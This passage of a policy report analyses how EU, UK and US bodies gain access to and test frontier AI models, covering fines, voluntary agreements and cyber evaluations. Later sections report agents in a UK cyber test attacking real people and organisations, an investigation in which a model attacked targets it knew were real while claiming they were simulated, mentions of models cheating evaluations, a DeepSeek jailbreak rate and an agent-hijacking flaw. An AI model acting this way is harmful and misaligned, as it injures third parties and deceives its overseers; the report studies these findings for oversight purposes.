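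The procedural rules of July 2026 allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find at first sight (*prima facie*) that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The power to block a model may be the most important in the rules and also the most vulnerable in court. Under the Act, the Commission was to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings. A provider could argue that this power is neither, and that only Parliament and the Council could have granted it. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider just for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 doesn't mention such orders.

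### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office prefers to settle matters before using these powers. The European Commission's first tool of choice is what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", informal conversations with providers about their testing and safeguards. The Commission planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026.

The Act itself provides for a more formal "structured dialogue", which the Office can choose to start before it requests information, access or measures. Before an evaluation, the Office uses the dialogue to learn about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. Before a request for measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

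For example, a provider whose model is too good at finding software flaws might offer to restrict that ability to vetted security firms. The Commission would get a safeguard within weeks or months, and the provider would avoid an order. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by offering to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the rules. However, other providers learn less about what the law requires, because nobody has ruled on it.

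If a provider breaks a binding commitment, the European Commission can reopen a closed case. It is less certain that the Commission can fine the provider for the broken commitment alone, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a commitment is something the provider offered. The Commission could presumably solve this by formally requesting the same measure, but it would lose time.

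### The provider's rights

Article 94, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), applies the safeguards in Article 18 of the EU's general law on product safety checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority must give exact grounds for any measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and allow at least ten working days for comments beforehand. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

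Providers have stronger rights when the Commission is considering a fine. It must send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to respond. Providers can see the documents the findings are based on, with business secrets removed. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted versions under confidentiality terms.

### The fines

Published accounts disagree about what a provider risks by withholding information. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, has no such tier. It sets one ceiling, 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for four kinds of conduct:

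- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access for an evaluation.

The lower figure probably comes from Article 99, which sets it for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify AI products. A provider that hides a dangerous test result from the Commission therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that never ran the test. This seems like the right policy, since a lower maximum would have given providers a reason to hide bad results.

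To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% of turnover is larger. A start-up with €50 million in revenue could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Act's proportionality requirement makes that unlikely.

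Christoph compares the 3% ceiling on fines with 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and 6% under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Providers of general-purpose models therefore face the lowest ceiling of the three, even though only their duties deal with mass-casualty weapons and loss of control.

Enforcement may matter more than the percentage. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and Christoph notes that critics have accused some of them of being inconsistent and understaffed. The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as it does the Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms, so a provider can't benefit from being based in a country with a lenient regulator.

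### A worked case: refusing access

Suppose a provider with €50 billion of worldwide turnover releases a new model in the EU in January 2027. The provider reports to the AI Office that the model scored low on cyberattack tests, but officials suspect that the company's testers didn't try very hard.

Officials would probably raise this informally first. If the answers didn't satisfy them, the Commission would send a request for information asking for the full test records, perhaps within three weeks. In this example, the provider sends only a summary. The Commission could already start working towards a fine for an incomplete answer, but it wants to test the model.

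The Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission drafts a decision demanding the model's weights and a version without safeguards. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", so the provider should get ten working days to comment. The provider replies that handing over the weights would expose them to theft, and offers ordinary API access instead. The concern about theft is fair, so the Commission agrees to have its experts work on the provider's own servers. It sets a 30-day deadline, but the provider still refuses.

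The provider can ask for an extension before the deadline. It can also ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but it must comply in the meantime unless the courts suspend it.

When the deadline passes, the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The provider now has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the most it can impose is

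0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion.

Under the lower tier that Christoph describes, the maximum would have been €500 million. For a provider with the same turnover, the maximum would be €2 billion under the GDPR and €3 billion under the Digital Services Act. The €1.5 billion maximum is about 11 days of the provider's sales, and the actual fine would probably be well below it.

The ten working days, the 30-day deadline and the 21-day reply period add up to about 65 days from draft decision to fine, but the process would almost certainly take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, two years later.

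The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The provider is unlikely to escape a fine through delay alone, because the Commission has five years after the refusal ends to impose one. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count.

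The AI Office may still not have seen the model after the provider has paid the fine. Article 101 mentions in passing "periodic penalty payments", which mount up until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them and gives the Commission no express power to impose them. The Commission could demand access again and impose a second fine if the provider refused.

Or the AI Office could use its general power to restrict or withdraw the model. It would have to rely on this power because it cannot require new safeguards without first evaluating the model, which the provider has prevented. It could argue that nobody can vouch for a model whose provider keeps inspectors out. That argument seems strong, though no court has considered it. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe could lose up to €10 billion a year if it lost that market, so this threat would probably influence it more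 than the fine.

### Who decides, and which models escape

The articles allow the Commission to request information, evaluate models and fine providers, but do not require it to. Officials in the AI Office can conclude that a model is dangerous, but the Commission, a political body with other interests to weigh, decides whether to restrict it. Central enforcement is faster than the GDPR's enforcement by national authorities, and it applies a single standard. But it leaves the decision to act with one political body, whereas the national authorities are independent of government.

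A grace period for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also limits the AI Office's powers until August 2027. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to document which of their models the grace period covers. It should make little difference to frontier risk, since the leading developers have replaced most of their 2025 models.

Models that a company uses only internally are a more serious problem, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, which means supplying them "for distribution or use" there in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether this includes internal use.

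The Act arguably covers models that a developer uses internally, because the definition of placing a model on the market doesn't require an outside customer. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law expressly includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. On this reading, a developer that gives a model to staff in its Dublin office to make them more productive may have placed it on the market. The Act also covers AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", so it might cover a model built into an internal coding assistant.

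The case against relies on two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. A company could argue that a model it uses only to design better models is solely for research.

Pistillo concludes that the provisions are compatible. The Act could apply to internal use of an AI system, or of a model built into one, unless research is the sole purpose of that use. Work done before the internal use is probably exempt. On this reading, a company that also let the model write code for its commercial products would find the research exemption harder to claim, because research must be the sole purpose.

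In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Dublin would be covered. A model that only helps to train its successor is a harder case. The Commission could argue that the model was essential to the successor that the company later sold, and the company would answer that it was doing research. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding, so a court would have to decide.

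Papadatos's view that models used only internally fall outside the Act may be right for pure research. It is probably wrong for most other internal uses if the courts follow the Commission. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, avoids this dispute by naming internal use explicitly, and the EU could do the same by amending the Act again.

The gap is smaller for models that a company later releases. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, so the provider has to account for the period before release, which can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company that keeps its best model internal indefinitely and uses it to build the next one may never have to show it to the AI Office.

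A company can also stay outside the Act by not offering its model in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act might still apply if another business sold a product in Europe with the model built in, but this is also unconfirmed. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is likewise limited to the EU. If it withdrew a model because it helped people make biological weapons, the provider could keep selling the model in the United States, and Europeans would still be exposed to whatever users there did with it.

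## How do institutes without legal powers get access to models, and what does it yield?

The UK institute and the US center get access to unreleased models because the developers agree to it. The developers often provide versions with the safeguards switched off, and receive the test results early enough to fix problems before release. This testing has produced some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. But in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to withhold their new models from the UK institute, which had no legal power to obtain them.

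### What the agreements cover

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the center, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such memorandums are statements of intent that courts usually can't enforce. These two were to give the center access to major new models before and after public release. The center and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the center planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

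In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In 2024 NIST described the work as safety research across a range of risks, but its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts national security first. One purpose of the new agreements is to help the government understand the state of international competition in AI.

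Under the 2026 agreements, developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon may still be capable of it, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the center can run tests on classified systems. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the UK institute, it similarly said that only governments can run some national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

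NIST's announcements include no commitment to give the center a model's weights or a way to stop the company from logging the tests. The Commission can now demand both. A company could still agree to give the center either one.

They also leave open who may publish the results. In Britain, the Department said that the institute would share its findings with the public, other governments and companies as "appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion. The UK institute has used that discretion to publish results for named models. The US center used to do the same, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would disclose its voluntary framework for vetting new models only to the companies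 that might take part.

### What happens when a developer refuses

Suppose the provider in the earlier example, with its €50 billion turnover, refuses to let the UK institute test its new model. The institute can ask again, complain to ministers or tell the newspapers, but it cannot set a deadline or propose a fine, because the company has broken no law. Testing the model after its public release is a poor substitute, because the safeguards will be on and the company may be able to see the test questions. The US center would be in the same position. The EU, by contrast, could fine the provider up to €1.5 billion for refusing access to a model covered by the Act.

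In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the institute would not get these models either.

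This was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment. Britain had no way to penalise either company.

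The White House changed its mind in October. Rozen (2026) relayed the news on 11 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already withheld by 9 September. The three models released on 22 September had been out for 19 days by the reversal, so any later testing came too late to influence their release.

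The AI Office's powers would have helped with only some of these models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so it was probably never on the EU market and the Commission could not have demanded access to it. The Commission could have demanded access to Opus 5.5 if Anthropic was selling it in Europe, whatever the White House preferred.

In the United States, too, a company can legally turn the center down, but the administration has other ways to put pressure on it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic then revoked access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to stagger its next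 release. OpenAI did so, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

A presidential order that month had promised a voluntary process for sharing models 30 days before release, but OpenAI executives said that no such process existed yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed "all that voluntary". Neither company is reported to have been in trouble for refusing a test. But the center, unlike the UK institute, belongs to the department that issued the directive, and a company deciding whether to cooperate has good reason to consider that.

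### What the tests have found

The UK institute's best-known evaluation of 2026 is probably its test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is "capture-the-flag" challenges, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. The model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

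The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to take over from start to finish. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

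These figures could underestimate or overestimate how well the model would do in a real attack. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. But the test networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside them.

The institute later tested a newer version of the same model, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

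| Cyber range | Mythos Preview, first test | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The first solution of "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to chance. The AI Security Institute concluded that a later version of a model can change the estimate of what frontier models can do, even without a new release. A single test before launch can therefore become outdated even if the product's name stays the same. Under the EU's code, a provider may have up to six months to update its report on such a model.

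Developers have also fixed problems that the institutes found. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. The center's staff could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing.

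The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. One cyber evaluation went wrong from 25 to 28 July 2026, when AI agents targeted real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs.

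The institute said that the attempts failed and that, to its knowledge, they caused no real-world harm. Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both accounts can be true, since a failed attack can still waste people's time, but the institute was reporting on its own mistake and had a reason to choose the milder description. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

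The follow-up may prove more useful than the original test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why the model had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

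A developer can dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a simulated test by pointing out that the model believed the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence, because the model's belief may be an excuse. The AI Office will have to decide whether to do so when it reads providers' reports on loss of control.

### Is it an advantage to have no powers?

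Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that a company will show more to a body that can't punish it. If a company gives the AI Office a worrying test result, the Commission might later use it as evidence for a fine. A company that is open with the UK institute mainly risks bad publicity. The institute also doesn't have to fight the company in court and can start testing as soon as the two sides agree.

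The US center has tested models before their developers released them, whereas the AI Office may not receive a provider's report until the day of release or later. Findings are more useful before release because the developer can still retrain the model or delay the launch.

But trust between an institute and a company wasn't enough in September 2026. Anthropic had worked with the UK institute for years, and nothing suggests that the two had fallen out. A third party asked Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic had no obligation to Britain that it could cite in reply. A legal duty would have given it one. The argument from trust overlooks that binding powers can protect a willing company from pressure by its own government.

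Supporters also often cite hiring as an advantage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the UK institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. The US center has no more power over companies than the UK institute, yet it has struggled. According to ABC News, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Money and political support seem to explain the difference better than legal powers do. A regulator with a generous budget and freedom from ordinary civil service pay rules could presumably recruit the same people.

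A voluntary institute avoids litigation, but as a result it has no neutral way to settle a dispute over access. The White House ended the September episode by changing its policy. If it hadn't, the institute would have had nobody to appeal to.

A government could give a testing institute a legal right to examine models but no say over what happens to them. The institute would have more power than a voluntary evaluator and less than a regulator that does its own testing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has a similar combination of powers, since it can subpoena evidence but cannot fine an airline or write safety rules. Companies would probably be more guarded with such an institute than with one they had invited in, particularly if it shared its findings with regulators. But most of the benefit of separating testing from regulation comes from keeping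 the power to punish elsewhere, and a right of access doesn't affect that. Britain would need legislation to do this, and the proposals for compulsory access there could follow this design.

The AI Office's staff may learn about a model in an informal conversation and later help prepare a fine for the same provider, so a cautious company will have its lawyers read every answer first.

### Does dependence soften the findings?

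An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model might go easy on that developer. Without falsifying anything, it could delay a report until after the model's launch or share the worst result only in a private briefing. The public would have little chance of noticing either.

For the UK institute, the evidence mostly points the other way. Its cyber results for Mythos Preview don't prove much, since a finding that a model is the most capable hacker yet tested is also good advertising for its developer. The investigation of Mythos 5 is better evidence because its findings were unwelcome to the developer: the model attacks people it knows to be real and makes up reasons for doing so. The institute published this in October 2026, just after the White House had again allowed it access to new models.

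The timing shows why critics worry about retaliation. The institute disclosed the July incident on 4 August, and five weeks later the press reported that Anthropic had withheld its next Mythos model. Retaliation seems unlikely, because Stan's account connects the decision to the White House and Anthropic published its own assessment alongside the institute's in October. But an institute without legal powers can't rule out retaliation at the time, and that uncertainty might influence its next report.

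The American evidence is more worrying and harder to interpret. After news that the center's officials had begun reporting informally to the White House, some critics told ABC News that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. The pressure they fear therefore comes from politicians as well as companies. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

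The center has been blunt about models whose developers it doesn't depend on. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. An evaluator that is harsh only toward developers it doesn't depend on might publish such a result, but so might an impartial one if DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker, which they probably were. Outsiders would need to see the center's results for American models to tell which explanation is right, and they have seen only a handful of its 40 or more evaluations.

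There appears to be no public case of either institute changing a finding to please a developer, but this is weak reassurance because the people who would know work at the institute or the company.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That is overstated, given what the UK institute publishes, but the objection to companies selecting their own assessors is fair. The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and collect fees from companies that opt in.

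The White House has so far chosen the arrangement the Federation objects to. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Legal powers wouldn't remove the problem completely. The AI Office also prefers informal talks, and its officials may hesitate to annoy a provider whose engineers explain things to them every week. But unlike the voluntary institutes, the Office can still get its information if the talks break down.

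### How the AI Office uses this expertise

The AI Office doesn't have enough people who can do what the UK institute does. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on the four risks that the code requires companies to assess. ABC News puts the UK institute's budget at roughly $80 million a year. The Commission will also compete with AI companies for contractors, and the six American pledges should increase demand for auditors. Auditors that work for these companies may then have trouble showing the Commission that they are independent.

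The Office's other source of expertise is the international network of AI safety institutes, where it represents the EU. Governments launched the network in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, several of them set up with British help. The network's members run joint tests. In one on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and the UK institute led the work on cybersecurity. The members were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored.

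That focus on method suits the AI Office, because a provider facing a fine would challenge how the Commission tested its model, and small choices such as the token budget can greatly change a result. The Commission could defend a method more easily if several governments had already agreed on it. The Commission can also use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, which evaluators in several countries, including the United States, have adopted.

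The network cannot supply the models, however. Joint exercises don't entitle the Office to see what the UK institute found in an unreleased system, and a company that shares a model with the institute in confidence may not want the results to reach an EU regulator. The Department promised in 2023 to share findings with countries where developers would release their models, but only where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

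The Office will therefore have to rely on its own access for its own cases, and American policy could obstruct that too. If the US government again limited what companies may show to foreigners, a provider might face both an EU demand for a model without safeguards and an American order not to hand it over. The easiest way to avoid this conflict would be to keep the model off the EU market.

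## What happened to the American center after January 2025?

As of December 2026, the US center is still open, under its third name. It never had powers over companies, but since January 2025 it has lost the presidential order behind its creation, its general brief on safety, three directors and most of its freedom to publish. In June 2026 President Trump gave the lead on measuring models' hacking abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service.

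| Date | Event | Measure of durability affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Legal existence |
| February 2025 | The first director leaves | Capacity |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Secretary changes the name and the remit | Scope |
| April to July 2026 | Two more directors leave | Capacity |
| May 2026 | The center deletes its announcement of new testing agreements | Use |
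| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA in charge of cyber benchmarks | Scope |
| June 2026 | Officials tell the center to pause its public reports | Use |
| Autumn 2026 | The center takes its third name | None |
| November 2026 | The press reports that staff answer informally to the White House | Possibly use |

Publishing counts as use here because a body that can't give orders has influence mainly through what it tells people.

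### A new name and remit in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The institute was created because of the order, but the Commerce Department had set it up, so it stayed open until the department decided otherwise. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from the center's name in June. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". FedScoop judged that the center's main role was more or less the same.

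That is truer of the center's methods than of its subjects. The table compares the tasks the Commerce Department announced in 2023 with NIST's current list. The current list is largely the 2025 remit with "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI".

| Subject | Tasks announced in 2023 | Current list |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help develop standards for safety, security and testing | Develop guidelines on security and help industry write voluntary standards |
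| AI-generated material | Set standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Risks | Give researchers somewhere to test for emerging risks | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Developers | Not mentioned, though agreements followed in 2024 | Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
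| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Assess rivals' models, how widely people adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors or spread foreign influence |
| Other governments | Not mentioned | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and ensure US dominance of international standards |

The center kept its standards work and voluntary testing. It also gained a large assignment on Chinese models and a diplomatic assignment that puts it in opposition to the kind of rules the AI Office enforces.

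The word "demonstrable" may be the most important change. A tester can demonstrate that a model can break into a network, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a model would escape its operators' control before it has done so. Of the four risks the EU's code makes compulsory, the center's list clearly covers weapons and cyberattacks. It covers manipulation only where a foreign model is involved, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

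The list of demonstrable risks starts with "such as", so the center could work on loss of control without new instructions. It has already done some related work, including a research blog post about models that cheat in evaluations. But a director could also drop the subject without changing the remit.

In May 2026, NIST said the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with companies to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's main policy document on AI. The companies kept cooperating, so the center still had access to their models, although the 2025 changes had narrowed its scope.

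### Directors and a deleted announcement

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the center, but he was out after four days. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department says it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns, partly out of dislike for Anthropic. That seems plausible, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to lift its restrictions on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

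Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that the job was always meant to be temporary. But the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick, citing public reports that the White House had ousted both men and asking for the reasons (Khanna, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but according to ABC News it still hadn't by 8 November.

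On 5 May the center publicised its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the page announcing them was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said staff were told to remove the page but not told why.

An explanation came in August, when CNN's Gold reported in *'It feels like early COVID'* that, according to her sources, the White House had thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. Officials also told the center to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies. This was odd because the center runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who work on AI and national security.

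### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Federation of American Scientists paper describe a process with three main steps:

1. The NSA and other security agencies develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
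2. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The developer can refuse at the third step. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that the developer has no choice about the second. At that step, the NSA applies the label using a classified benchmark that the developer can't see or contest.

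An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the reduction to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

The order left the center with a minor role. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST among the agencies that help write a framework for companies to disclose their models, but not among those developing the classified benchmarks. The center formally lost little, since its remit already limited it to leading unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers do allow testing on classified systems. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

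If the NSA tests models thoroughly, the government could keep testing for frontier risks even with a smaller role for the center. But the order selects models by their cyber capabilities alone. A model that was poor at hacking would not be "covered", even if it could give expert help with a pathogen or was good at deceiving its operators. The center can still test such models under its own agreements, so testing for these risks depends more than before on an office with about 30 staff.

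The order provided no new money and set 1 August as the deadline for defining a covered model. On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the tests or a start date. Later that month, Gold found that people inside the AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review.

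This secrecy makes it hard to judge how much the framework is used. The NSA might be testing every important American model or almost none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. This would take some extra time, but it would provide the missing outside check without making the benchmarks public.

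### What the center stopped publishing, and when

The center seems to have stopped publishing its research more gradually than an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November suggested.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order. The Journal expected the center to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details.

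Yet the center published two assessments the following month. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed on 23 July. The center produced the second report jointly with the UK institute and updated it on 12 August. So either the June instruction had exceptions or officials relaxed it.

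Different kinds of publication appear to have stopped at different times:

- **American models.** In late 2024 the center and the UK institute published their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the 2025 renaming, the center's published evaluations of named models appear to have been of Chinese ones, with American models included for comparison. This change came well before the June instruction.
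- **Chinese censorship and propaganda.** Trump's AI Action Plan told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The center's DeepSeek report of September 2025 did this. By August 2026, Khanna was asking why its latest evaluations left the subject out. The key findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention it.
- **New assessments of any model.** The update of 12 August seems to be the last. In late November the center's home page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news.

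The administration probably let the July reports through because they concerned Chinese models that anyone could soon download, which left little to keep secret and no American developer to embarrass. The Kimi K3 report was also good publicity for American companies. In The Last Ones, the simulated network described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained the ability to run their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

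The GLM-5.2 results were less favorable to American models. The center found that this free Chinese model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A government that only wanted to promote American models might not have published that finding.

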